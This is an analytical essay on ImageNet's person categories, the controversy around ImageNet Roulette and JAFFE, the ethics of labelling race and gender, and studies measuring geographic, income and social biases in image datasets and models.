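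A model can learn a category only if the pictures in it have something visible in common, so anyone who trains a model on "debtor" assumes that debtors look alike. Balancing the category, with equal numbers of men and women and of light-skinned and dark-skinned people, would help because the model could no longer use gender or skin colour as a clue. But it would still label strangers as debtors by their appearance.

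The argument is much weaker for "scuba diver". A viewer can see the diving gear, and a wider mix of divers should help a model recognise all of them. Crawford and Paglen partly allow for this. They borrow the linguist George Lakoff's idea that "apple" is a better example of a noun than "light", and "light" a better one than "health". They criticise ImageNet for treating all nouns alike.

The objection to sorting people into visual categories hardly applies to the challenge set, which has three person categories, although Crawford and Paglen say it has none. A picture of a man holding a tench is filed under "tench", and that label doesn't classify the man. Crawford and Paglen also object that people in the pictures weren't asked for their consent, and that objection still applies to him. But the shortage of people over 60 in the challenge set comes from which pictures the team collected, and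 different pictures would fix it.

Crawford and Paglen also object to the purpose of balanced datasets, an objection that would apply even if every label were accurate. After critics showed that IBM's facial recognition often failed on darker skin, the company assembled Diversity in Faces, a dataset of almost a million Flickr photographs, and tried to balance it across features such as skull shape and facial symmetry. Crawford and Paglen compare this to nineteenth-century skull measuring and argue that it mainly makes surveillance more efficient.

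### ImageNet Roulette

To show the person categories at work, Paglen's studio trained a neural network on them alone, leaving out proper nouns. Wired (2019) puts the number of categories at 2,395. Anyone could upload a photograph to the project's website, ImageNet Roulette, which processed it in three steps:

1. A face detector searched the photograph for faces.
2. The network chose a label for each face, or for the whole scene if the detector found no face.
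3. The site returned the photograph with the label on it and a box around any face.

Some labels were sensible. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System* reports that John F. Kennedy was labeled "politician" and the broadcaster Diane Sawyer "newsreader". But Wired's reporter was labeled "a person of no influence". The critic Orit Gat (2019) describes a man who was labeled "swot, grind, nerd" with his glasses on, "rape suspect" with them off, and "first offender" after he rearranged his hair and smiled.

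*Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) mentions the labels that two journalists received. Julia Carrie Wong of the Guardian was labeled with an ethnic slur. Jamal Jordan of the New York Times got the same string of words for a Black person, several of them offensive, for each picture he uploaded.

The same month, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove about half of the person images. The Art Newspaper reported that Crawford and Paglen applauded this as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues. They said they had made their point with Roulette. The website was due to close within days, but the installation in Milan would stay open.

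The team had already been reviewing the dataset for a year when ImageNet Roulette appeared, so Roulette did not start the clean-up. The publicity may have affected when the team announced its results, and it certainly brought those results a larger audience.

### What the labels are evidence of

Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls the project a provocation that lets the training set "speak for itself". But the labels also depended on how the studio built the tool. The network apparently had to assign every photograph a label for a kind of person, even if none fit. An even spread of probability over 2,395 labels would give each one 0.04%, so a label could rank first with a probability of 1%.

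The network also seems to have learned from whole pictures, while the site gave it only faces. Crawford and Paglen do not mention cropping the training pictures. If the studio did not crop them, the site's face images lacked the clothes and surroundings that would have helped the network most with a label like "skier".

A label that changes from "nerd" to "rape suspect" when a man takes off his glasses is mostly noise. This supports Crawford and Paglen's view that such categories have no visual basis, but it is not evidence of a demographic pattern. Wong's and Jordan's results suggest such a pattern, which would be unsurprising in a network trained on racial categories, but nobody seems to have measured whether Roulette gave dark-skinned people insulting labels more often than light-skinned people. Measuring this would require a large set of faces labeled by skin tone.

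ImageNet Roulette is also poor evidence about the models most people used. A model trained on the challenge set can't label anyone a debtor, because only three of its 1,000 labels name a kind of person, and "debtor" isn't one of them. Models trained on the 2011 version of full ImageNet did learn the person categories. Developers who adapt such a model to another task usually replace the layer that produces the labels, so the adapted model no longer outputs them, though it may keep some of what it learned from them.

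ImageNet Roulette did show that a model trained on these labels will readily apply them to strangers. Anyone could have discovered that ImageNet contained the labels by reading the list, without a neural network. But the list had been online for ten years with little public attention, so drawing attention to it was an achievement in itself.

### The assumptions behind the collection

*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*, by Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and three colleagues, examines how a dataset like ImageNet came to seem reasonable. Denton and colleagues analysed the main texts about ImageNet's creation and influence, whereas most earlier critics had examined what datasets contain. The paper identifies three recurring assumptions in these texts: that more data is better, that computation can settle what a picture means, and that some of the labour behind a dataset can go unmentioned.

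The founding paper has examples of all three: the target of 50 million images, the table of vote probabilities, and the lack of information about who the workers were.

In *Lines of Sight*, an essay for general readers, the same five researchers trace ImageNet's faults to WordNet, search engines and crowdwork. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that searches for "professor" or "CEO" favoured white men, while "unprofessional hairstyles" brought up Black people. They also show that ImageNet's scale was a choice. Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who worked on WordNet, had earlier wanted to illustrate each word with a single picture, and Li took the name ImageNet from that abandoned project.

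This method is good at finding what the dataset's makers valued and what they left out, but it cannot measure how much WordNet, the search engines or the workers each contributed to the mix of people in the pictures.

Hanna and colleagues also reject more data as a general solution. If every failure is treated as a lack of data, they argue, only companies with enormous stores of it will seem able to build fair systems, and those companies will have a reason to collect even more without asking. The essay's opening example fits poorly with this argument. A self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, and its software made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. Hanna and colleagues point out that test data with few jaywalkers would misrepresent how such a car performs, a problem that more images of jaywalkers would help with. Their objection holds against relying on data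 alone, which is how they phrase it elsewhere in the essay.

### Auditors label people too

IBM had three online workers estimate the age and gender of each person in its dataset. Crawford and Paglen compare this to guessing people's weight at a carnival. The audits of ImageNet also relied on online workers or models to guess from photographs. If the objection holds against IBM, it seems to hold against the audits too.

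Luccioni and Crawford go further than the 2019 essay. They call the practice "automated essentialism", meaning the assumption that a person has a fixed, visible identity that a central authority can define. They consider it inherently problematic to label people's identity from images without consent.

Luccioni and Crawford, however, had to judge race and gender from the pictures to find only Black men under "rapper" and only men in business suits under "legal representative". If the objection is taken literally, it rules out these findings, which are some of the best evidence for it.

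A narrower version of the objection would avoid the contradiction. Under it, it would be wrong to attach a label to an individual, publish it, or train a system to repeat it, but acceptable to judge a sample to describe the whole collection. The ImageNet team came close to this position by keeping its labels private.

### Four datasets, four versions of "White"

Even a private count needs meaningful categories. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) studied how the makers of face databases define race and gender. It found that most makers gave no source for their definitions, and that few of those who labelled people explained how they did it.

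Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, measured how far such labels agree across datasets. They trained a neural network on each of four face datasets that use the categories Black, White, Asian and South Asian, so that each network learned its dataset's way of assigning race. All four networks started from one already trained on ImageNet. Each network then labelled faces from all four datasets.

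The network trained on the BFW dataset matched the existing labels for 90.3% of the faces held back from BFW, but only 72.2% on average for the other three datasets. The network trained on FairFace matched 85.7% for faces held back from FairFace and 81.0% on average for the other three.

Khan and Fu scored the agreement among the four networks with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

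kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much labellers agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. If labellers agreed 85% of the time and chance alone would produce 25% agreement, kappa would be 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.8.

Khan and Fu also collected photographs of eight ethnic groups, two from the region each category is supposed to cover. The table gives the agreement for each category, averaged over the four datasets, and the agreement for its two groups.

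| Category | Agreement | Group with more agreement | Group with less agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.78 | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Asian | 0.73 | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asian | 0.65 | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| White | 0.62 | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |

The samples of ethnic groups are small, with 27 to 49 faces each, but the differences are large. Khan and Fu suspect that the datasets' high agreement about who is Black reflects a narrow stereotype of what a Black person looks like. An auditor's estimate of the share of white people in ImageNet could depend on which of these networks the auditor used.

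The networks might also have disagreed because each was trained without certain kinds of face. To test this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three and trained a network on each part. On average, networks trained on parts of the same dataset agreed with one another slightly more than networks trained on different datasets, even though they were trained on only a third as many faces. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow different rules. But the gap is small, at 3% to 9%, and parts of one dataset also share a source and a style of photograph, so the evidence for different rules is suggestive at best.

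### Lyons's complaint about the exhibition

The sharpest criticism of Crawford and Paglen came from Michael Lyons, who created the JAFFE dataset with two colleagues by photographing ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen used JAFFE as their main example of how a training set is built, and exhibited more than a hundred of its pictures in Milan.

The women had agreed to non-commercial scientific research. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, reports that nobody asked them about an art show, and that visitors' and press photographs of the display then spread online. Getty Images offered for sale a photograph in which a woman's face was clearly recognisable. The Fondazione Prada, which hosted the show, maintained that the show was non-commercial scientific research, but it sold tickets and a catalogue. Crawford had said in an interview that people who saw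 their own face could have it removed, but Lyons replies that people have to consent before their images are used.

He is right about this, and Crawford and Paglen's own essay supports him, since it criticizes ImageNet for using people's photographs without their knowledge. That doesn't make their argument about labels wrong.

Lyons also disputes Crawford and Paglen's account of JAFFE. They write that its purpose was to help machines recognise emotions, and that it assumes a fixed link between a woman's expression and her true feelings. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, Lyons (2021) answers that his team made it in 1996 to compare a mathematical model of vision with the ratings of 60 human observers. The file supplied with the pictures includes a warning that expressions are always mixtures of emotions. When the women posed fear, observers rated fear highest in only 25% of the pictures.

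Crawford and Paglen misdescribed what the makers of JAFFE intended, but their criticism fits some of its later users better. JAFFE became a common benchmark for programs that classify expressions, and Lyons himself doubts that many of the engineers who used it had thought much about the psychology of emotion.

Lyons calls ImageNet's person labels "bizarre and demeaning" and says he shares Crawford and Paglen's broader aims. He also argues that correcting the categories would never make surveillance fair, because surveillance gives the watcher power over the watched. In July 2021 he reported that the journal AI & Society had retracted its version of *Excavating AI*. The journal also published a correction that directs readers to the original online, so the retraction may have been temporary.

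### What filtering does and does not answer

The ImageNet team's practical reply was that if bad labels lead to bad behaviour in later models, removing the labels should reduce that behaviour. Besides the unsafe categories, the team deleted those that people find hard to picture, such as "amoralist" and "monolingual". Deleting these addresses the objection to "debtor" quite directly.

Problems remain in the 158 categories left after filtering. Luccioni and Crawford ask why a person hanging up laundry should be labeled a "washerwoman", or a woman holding a child a "mother". They also found that "sleeper" includes many candid photographs of people asleep on trains and in parks, which a filter on words would not catch.

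The two sides are closer on balance between groups than they sound. Crawford and Paglen say that no neutral mix of people exists, and the ImageNet team let each user choose the mix. The two sides disagree about whether an improved version of a flawed practice is worth having. It seems worth having for anyone who would otherwise train on the 2011 version.

If ImageNet dropped every person category, as the critics want, the challenge set would hardly change. The people photographed with fish, dogs and saxophones would all remain, in the same proportions.

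### Measuring a disparity without labels

The strongest argument for labelling people is that measuring a gap between groups requires deciding who belongs to which group. Khan and Fu severely criticize racial categories, but they accept that measuring fairness in practice requires some reference to real social groups. They cite an argument by Hanna and colleagues that researchers cannot ignore race, because a person's perceived race affects how others treat them. On that view, researchers should record perceived race when the harm comes from how people are perceived.

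*Excavating AI* also relies on such labels. Its account of IBM starts from the finding that the company's software failed on people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru could show this for IBM's gender classifier only because they had labelled their test portraits by gender and skin type.

This argument justifies labelling a sample for a stated purpose, but not labelling everyone in a dataset, and it doesn't make the categories good ones. A crude category can hide the disparity an auditor is looking for. For example, if a model gets 5% of West African faces and 25% of East African faces wrong, and the "Black" category it is tested on is 95% West African and 5% East African, the overall error rate is 6%. That looks fine, so the auditor misses the higher error rate for East African faces.

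Researchers still act on both views. Audits such as *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) and *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) label perceived gender automatically. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that a system cannot infer gender from appearance and that people should be able to correct the label it gives them, as they would correct a person who got it wrong.

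That could work for someone using an app, but most people in ImageNet don't know they are in it, so they can't correct how they were categorized. Luccioni and Crawford prefer datasets whose subjects agree to take part, are paid, and state their own age and gender, but nobody can arrange this afterwards for photographs already collected from search engines.

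## Where in the world the pictures come from

An auditor can identify which country a photograph comes from without judging how anyone in it looks, which avoids much of the objection to labelling people. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues did this in *No Classification without Representation* (2017) for the full ImageNet and for Open Images, a collection released in 2016 of about 9 million links to freely licensed photographs. About 45% of the ImageNet pictures whose country they could identify came from the United States.

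### How the pictures got a country

Neither dataset records where its pictures come from. Shankar and colleagues inferred the country from indirect clues, such as the text that accompanied a picture and information about its web address. They accept that some results may be wrong, but think the errors are unlikely to change the broad pattern. These clues may also identify the website's country rather than the one in the picture, so a photograph of a wedding in Lagos on a British travel site could count as British.

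They identified the country for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. For ImageNet, they started with the 14 million pictures in the 2011 release and report only that they identified the country for a smaller share. The last two columns of the table, which are not in the paper, compare the ImageNet shares with approximate shares of the world's population in 2011.

| Country | Located Open Images (%) | Located ImageNet (%) | World population (%) | Representation gap, ImageNet (points) |
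|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 45 | 4 | +41 |
| India | 2 | 2.1 | 18 | −16 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 19 | −18 |

Among ImageNet pictures with a known location, the United States supplied more than 80 times as many per person as India. In Open Images, six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of the pictures with a known location.

World population is a demanding baseline for web pictures, since most people were not online in 2011. But China already had more internet users than the United States, so a lack of internet access can't explain China's 1% share. ImageNet's makers had also translated their queries into Chinese. Either the translated queries found few pictures from China, or Shankar and colleagues failed to identify many of them from the clues they used.

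The second possibility matters because more than three quarters of the pictures in Open Images, and apparently an even larger share of those in ImageNet, still have no known country. The pictures that could be located are not a random sample. If the clues used to locate them worked better on English text, for example, the estimated American share is too high.

For India to account for 18% of all the pictures in Open Images, about 23% of the unlocated ones would have to come from there, which is 11 times its share of the located ones. That is hard to believe, so the shortage of Indian pictures is probably real, even if its size is uncertain. The American share could more easily be off by several points. If 25% of the unlocated pictures were American, the overall share would be 27% instead of 32%. Nobody can make the same calculation for ImageNet because the paper doesn't report how many pictures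 were located.

DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) provide a partial check in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*. They used Flickr's location data to map the ImageNet pictures that came from Flickr, and also found far too few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. They published maps rather than percentages, and Flickr was only one of ImageNet's sources.

A model that estimates a photograph's location from its content could place the rest, but its estimates would be biased. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 48.8% for pictures of developed regions and 41.7% for less developed ones. *GeoBiaset* (2026) cites research in which models tended to wrongly place African photographs in richer countries. Such a model would probably make ImageNet look more Western than it is. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026)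 instead uses captions to locate the images in newer web collections.

### Bridegrooms labelled as chain mail

Shankar and colleagues also tested whether models recognised people from different countries equally well. They used two published models of the same design, one trained on the challenge set and one on Open Images. The category "bridegroom" suited the test because the challenge set includes it and weddings look different around the world.

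Workers in Hyderabad, India, searched the web for pictures that matched a label, such as "bridegroom", and came from a community they identified with. Two models, one of them trained on ImageNet, gave the bridegrooms in these pictures much lower scores than the bridegrooms in the standard test images. The ImageNet model often labelled them "chain mail", and sometimes "academic gown" or "vestment".

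Shankar and colleagues checked which parts of the pictures had most influenced the label. In every case they examined, it was the face, not the embroidered wedding clothes that the model might have mistaken for metal links. They found this surprising and did not explain it.

The Hyderabad test is flawed because the standard test images came from the same searches and votes as the training images. A model should therefore do better on them than on any newly collected pictures, wherever those are from. Comparing new pictures from different countries avoids this problem. Shankar and colleagues gathered web photographs from 15 countries and scored them with the model trained on Open Images. Photographs of bridegrooms from the United States and Australia scored consistently high, while scores for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely. For some other kinds of people, the country made little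 difference.

These results are presented only in charts, without accuracy figures. The gap may well be larger than the charts suggest, because another image classifier had selected the web photographs, and any bridegroom it failed to recognise would have been left out of the test.

### Household objects and household income

DeVries and colleagues at Facebook ran their test on photographs of objects rather than people. They used Dollar Street, a project that sent photographers into homes around the world to photograph the same everyday things, such as beds, stoves and toothbrushes. The project also recorded each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. After dropping abstract categories such as "most loved item", they had 20,455 photographs in 117 categories. The full set covered 264 homes in 54 countries.

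In February 2019 they ran the photographs through commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and through one model trained on public data. Human annotators counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five labels matched the object.

All six systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for families with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. Facebook's own system had a similar pattern.

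All the annotators lived in the United States, which might have affected what they accepted as a match. DeVries and colleagues looked at examples and thought the effect was very small, but they did not measure it.

The study is only indirect evidence about ImageNet. The companies' training data were not public, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gap came from ImageNet or similar collections.

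### Why the systems failed

Country and income are hard to separate because most of the poorest homes are in poor countries. DeVries and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on only the 2,221 photographs from India, and accuracy still rose with income. The small number of Indian pictures in the training data could explain this difference within India only if those pictures came mostly from richer homes, which is quite possible.

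Some objects look different from home to home. All six systems labelled a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month as food, and their labels included cheese, bread and turmeric. For soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, several systems at least included a sink or a tap in their labels, and one gave soap dispenser.

That example also involves the setting. A system can use a sink as a clue to soap, or a bathroom as a clue to a toothbrush, but a home without a bathroom lacks that clue. DeVries and colleagues infer both causes from examples and do not estimate how many errors each accounts for.

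DeVries and colleagues also point to dataset makers' reliance on English. Most start from a list of English nouns and search for pictures tagged with them. When the researchers searched Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in English and then in Hindi, the pictures looked clearly different. Translating the queries can't help with a garment or a festival that has no English name, because it never gets onto the list. ImageNet's list was also in English, so translating its queries did not solve this problem.

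Part of the income gap comes from Dollar Street's labels, which often describe how an object is used. For example, "refrigerator" includes the pots and pans that some poorer families use to keep food cool, so a system that answers "pot" is right but gets no credit. This kind of scoring error is more common for poorer homes, so it exaggerates the gap by an unknown amount. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabels the photographs by function, adds accurate names for culturally specific items and corrects earlier mistakes.

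### Country is not race or culture

The country where a photograph was taken affects who is likely to be in it, but doesn't establish their race. A collection taken entirely in the United States could contain many Black or Asian people or almost none, depending on who took the pictures and put them online. A photograph from Kenya may show a Danish tourist. So nobody can work out from ImageNet's 45% what share of the people pictured are white.

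The country where a picture was taken also doesn't reliably indicate the culture it shows. A photo of a Hindu wedding in New Jersey counts as American, and a photo of a wedding in Seoul with a white dress and a tiered cake counts as Korean. The Indian results show how much homes can differ within one country.

The country shares are also based on all the pictures Shankar and colleagues could trace to a country, including the many that show only a bird or a piece of furniture. Pictures of people might come from a wider or narrower range of countries than the rest, but there seems to be no published count by country of those pictures alone.

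The shares do support the weaker claim that people in places that supplied very few pictures, such as farming families in Ethiopia, are probably rare in ImageNet. The shares also raise a doubt about the American baseline in Dulhanty's thesis, since more than half of the located pictures came from other countries.

### Paying people to photograph their stoves

For *GeoDE* (2023), Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, including Olga Russakovsky from the ImageNet team, built a more balanced test set by commissioning new photographs. More than 4,500 paid workers supplied 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, spread roughly evenly over six regions. The pictures cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total.

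Even here, wording caused problems, and workers sent in too few pictures of stoves until the team explained that any electric, gas or induction cooking surface would count.

The team trained a simple classifier on 38,353 ImageNet pictures and tested it on GeoDE. This test gives more direct evidence about ImageNet than tests of the commercial systems do. The team also tested CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions from the web. For the last row of the table, they replaced 29,820 of the ImageNet training pictures with pictures from GeoDE.

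| Accuracy on GeoDE (%) | Africa | East Asia | South-East Asia | Americas | West Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 62.7 | 63.3 | 67.3 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| CLIP | 78.7 | 79.9 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Trained on ImageNet and GeoDE | 86.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 89.1 | 88.2 | 90.0 |

The differences between regions were larger for some objects than on average. CLIP recognised 88% of fences in Europe but 60% in Africa, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia.

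The gains in the last row are partly to be expected, since the classifier was trained on the same kind of picture it was tested on. The team therefore also tested it on Dollar Street. Slides by Ramaswamy (2023) show that the new training pictures raised accuracy there from 45% to 55% for Africa and from 75% to 80% for Europe. The choice of training pictures therefore affects the gap, but a set made up mostly of balanced pictures reduced it only from 30 points to 25. Europe's gain also suggests that something besides geography helped. Workers photographed ordinary things in use, while people tend to post more attractive or unusual pictures on the web.

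GeoDE is an easier test than Dollar Street. Its workers had to photograph each object in good light, with nothing in front of it, and make it fill at least a quarter of the picture. *DIG In* (2023) notes that Dollar Street sets no minimum size and concentrates on poor and remote places. GeoDE's workers also needed a camera phone and an account with the company that recruited them, so its pictures probably include few of the poorest homes. Because the team asked workers to keep people out of the pictures, GeoDE can't be used to test how well a model recognises categories of people, such as bridegrooms.

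### Whether the gap has narrowed

The accuracy gap between pictures from Europe and pictures from Africa seemed to be growing. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on Dollar Street and found that the gap was larger for models with higher accuracy on ImageNet. It more than tripled from the weakest models to the best, and was 17 points for the best version of CLIP.

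Some of that increase is arithmetic, because a model that recognises almost nothing fails everywhere and so has almost no gap. But the gap was also larger for CLIP than for the older ResNet models, which worked reasonably well and had an average gap of 14.5 points. Richards and colleagues had more success retraining only a model's last layer on more representative pictures, which cut the gap by over two thirds.

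Newer models from Meta have done somewhat better. *DINOv3* (2025) compares three generations on Dollar Street.

| Accuracy (%) | Low-income homes | High-income homes | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 65.9 | 85.6 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 74.0 | 89.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 76.7 | 90.7 |

The accuracy gap between photographs from high-income and low-income homes fell from 27 points with SEERv2 to 21 with DINOv3, and the gap between Europe and Africa fell from 20 to 14. Errors became rarer for both income groups, but the relative difference between them did not shrink. SEERv2 got photographs from low-income homes wrong 3.0 times as often as those from high-income homes, and DINOv3 did so 3.3 times as often.

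The income groups come from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), which sorts homes by the logarithm of their income. By its formula, a low income is below about $90 a month and a high income is above about $1,800. The dataset had only 289 households by then, so a difference of a point or two between models may mean little. Figures from different papers are even harder to compare. *DINOv2* (2023) reports a 25.7% drop in accuracy from Europe to Africa, but the table above shows a 17.5% drop for the same model.

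In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues at Google (2025) tested a family of models that recognise objects by matching pictures with text. The models scored 91% to 96% on GeoDE but only 51% to 57% on Dollar Street, where the gap between income levels was still 28 to 33 points. In models of the same size, the new training method reduced this gap by at most about two points.

These models also cast doubt on English as the main cause. An earlier model trained on many languages had an income gap of 31.6 points. The gap was 29.0 points for a SigLIP 2 model of the same size, even though 90% of its training pictures came from English web pages. Captions in more languages evidently don't help much if few of the pictures show poor homes.

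Training on more data reduces errors only slowly. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion pictures with text. Their largest model's error rate on Dollar Street was 50.0% with 1 billion pictures, 48.6% with 10 billion and 47.4% with 100 billion. They report that the largest dataset also reduced disparities in error between groups. But they found that common filters for selecting "high-quality" pictures removed some of the cultural variety, even at this scale.

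The most recent study, *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well a model will handle unfamiliar pictures, also finds that better models gain more accuracy on richer homes than on poorer ones. Its sample of 1,600 Dollar Street photographs starts at an income of $210 a month, so it leaves out the poorest families.

All these results concern image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers for other software to use. Many chatbots that answer questions about photographs contain such an encoder, but no one appears to have published a test of current chatbots on Dollar Street.

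## What models trained on ImageNet take from the imbalance

A network trained on ImageNet recognises everyday objects less well in Africa than in Europe, so gaps in the photographs can affect what a model does. The effect of gaps in who is pictured is harder to show, because few developers use an ImageNet model to label people. They mostly use it as a starting point for other tasks.

In pretraining, a neural network learns from a large general collection such as the challenge set. It learns weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to edges, textures, wheels or faces. In fine-tuning, a developer replaces the last layer, which sorts pictures into the 1,000 categories, and trains the network further on a smaller collection for a new task, adjusting either all the weights or only those in the new layer. An imbalance in ImageNet could therefore affect a system fine-tuned on balanced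 pictures, but only if the imbalance changes the pretrained network and the change survives fine-tuning.

### The basketball pictures

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, examined the challenge set's category "basketball", where people often appear. They wanted to know which pictures a standard network, ResNet-101, found typical of the category, and sorted the pictures in three steps:

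1. Change a picture very slightly, in the way that most weakens the network's answer. A person would not notice the change.
2. Repeat this up to ten times.
3. Call the picture a prototype if the network still labels it correctly after ten changes, and a criticism if the network gets it wrong after one.

| Basketball pictures | With a Black person (%) | With a white person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53 | 55 |
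| Prototypes | 78 | 44 |
| Criticisms | 20 | 90 |

The training images were fairly balanced, but the network classified pictures of Black players with the most confidence and pictures of white players with the least.

Stock and Cisse do not say how many pictures these percentages are based on. They seem to have used the validation images, and each category has only 50 of those. Nine prototypes and ten criticisms would give exactly the published figures, although larger numbers would fit too. With samples that small, chance would produce a gap this wide between the shares of Black players in the two groups about 2% of the time. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

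Prototypes might also differ from criticisms in ways other than skin colour. If more of the players were Black in professional games than in backyard ones, the network might be responding to the court and the jerseys. Stock and Cisse therefore collected pairs of similar photographs from the web in which the main visible difference was skin colour. The network labelled every picture of a Black person "basketball" and gave the other pictures different labels. These pairs are better evidence, but Stock and Cisse chose them by hand and do not report how many they tried.

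Stock and Cisse suggest that a balanced category can produce a lopsided model because Black people may be scarce in the other 999 categories. Suppose, with invented figures, that 700 basketball pictures show a Black person and 700 show a white person, while the rest of the challenge set has 6,300 pictures with a Black person and 139,300 with a white person. Basketball pictures would then make up 10% of all pictures with a Black person, but 0.5% of those with a white person. A network trained to predict the category would learn to use dark skin as a clue for basketball, even though the basketball pictures are evenly split.

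Stock and Cisse make clear that this is a hypothesis. They did not count Black people in the other categories, and no later audit of the challenge set has counted skin tone or race. The ImageNet team's skin labels fit the hypothesis, since "basketball player" had far more people with dark skin than the average category, but those pictures come from the person subtree. A proper test would add pictures of Black people to other categories, retrain the network and see whether the effect shrinks.

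If the hypothesis is right, balancing each category separately is not enough, and an auditor who looked only at the "basketball" category would have found nothing wrong.

### Associations learned without labels

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested two models that, unlike the basketball network, had learned from the challenge set's pictures without labels. iGPT learned to predict the next pixel in a picture, and SimCLRv2 learned to match two altered copies of the same photograph.

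Steed and Caliskan adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into pairs of categories. Someone who sorts faster when "male" shares a key with "career" than when it shares one with "family" is said to associate men with careers. A model has no reaction time, so they measured the similarity between pictures instead. A model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists shows how similarly the model represents the two pictures.

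Take pictures of men (X), women (Y), careers (A) and families (B). For each picture w of a man or woman:

s(w) = average similarity of w to A − average similarity of w to B

The effect size compares the two groups:

d = (average s for X − average s for Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose the pictures of men have an average similarity of 0.60 to career pictures and 0.55 to family pictures, so their s is 0.05. For women the figures are 0.58 and 0.56, so s is 0.02. If s has a standard deviation of 0.05 over all the pictures of men and women, d is (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.05, or 0.6, which is close to iGPT's actual result of 0.62. In this example, the women's pictures are also closer to careers than to families, but by less than the men's. A positive d only describes a difference between the groups. For groups of equal size, d can't exceed 2.

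The table shows eight of the 15 tests that Steed and Caliskan adapted from psychology. An asterisk marks results that would arise less than 5% of the time if the pictures were randomly shuffled between the two groups.

| Association tested | Pictures per group | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 | 1.69* |
| Men with career, women with family | 40 | 0.62* | 0.74* |
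| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 40 | 0.44* | −0.10 |
| Others pleasant, Arab Muslims unpleasant | 10 | 0.86* | 1.06* |
| Light skin pleasant, dark skin unpleasant | 7 | 1.26* | −0.19 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 6 | 0.86 | 1.38* |
| Thin people pleasant, fat people unpleasant | 10 | 1.67* | −0.30 |
| European Americans pleasant, African Americans unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 | −0.57 |

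Steed and Caliskan used a looser significance threshold of 10% and found eight of the 15 associations in at least one model. The two models gave 30 results, of which about three should pass that threshold by chance. Thirteen did, so the models had learned some of these associations. But at the 5% level, only the associations for careers and for Arab Muslims appeared in both models.

The results also depend heavily on the pictures used. In the last row, the effect sizes for both models point the opposite way from the human bias, though neither is statistically significant. That test used six photographs per race, too few to represent a race. When Steed and Caliskan tested iGPT again with 40 pictures each of white and Black people, the effect size was 1.16 in the expected direction.

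They then used iGPT to complete pictures of ten computer-generated people, five women and five men, generating the rest of each picture eight times from the head alone. The women wore a bikini or low-cut top in 21 of their 40 pictures. The men were shirtless or in low-cut tops in three of their 40, and wore suits or other work clothes in 17. This resembles the earlier finding that faces in the "bikini" category were mostly female and faces in "suit" mostly male, though ten starting faces is a small sample.

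Steed and Caliskan attribute the associations to how the training pictures portray people. For example, one of the pictures they use to represent "pleasant" shows a wedding, so a model might link white people with pleasantness if white couples appear in more of ImageNet's wedding photographs. This explanation is plausible, but they did not count such photographs or train a model on different ones.

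### Same photographs, different associations

Models trained on the same pictures can differ in bias, so the pictures can't be the whole explanation. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) ran 39 association tests on 11 models that had all learned from the challenge set without labels. The models had the same architecture and differed mainly in the training task. At a threshold of 1%, a model trained to tell how far a picture had been rotated showed no significant associations. Models trained to match altered copies of a photograph, as SimCLRv2 was, showed 8 to 12.

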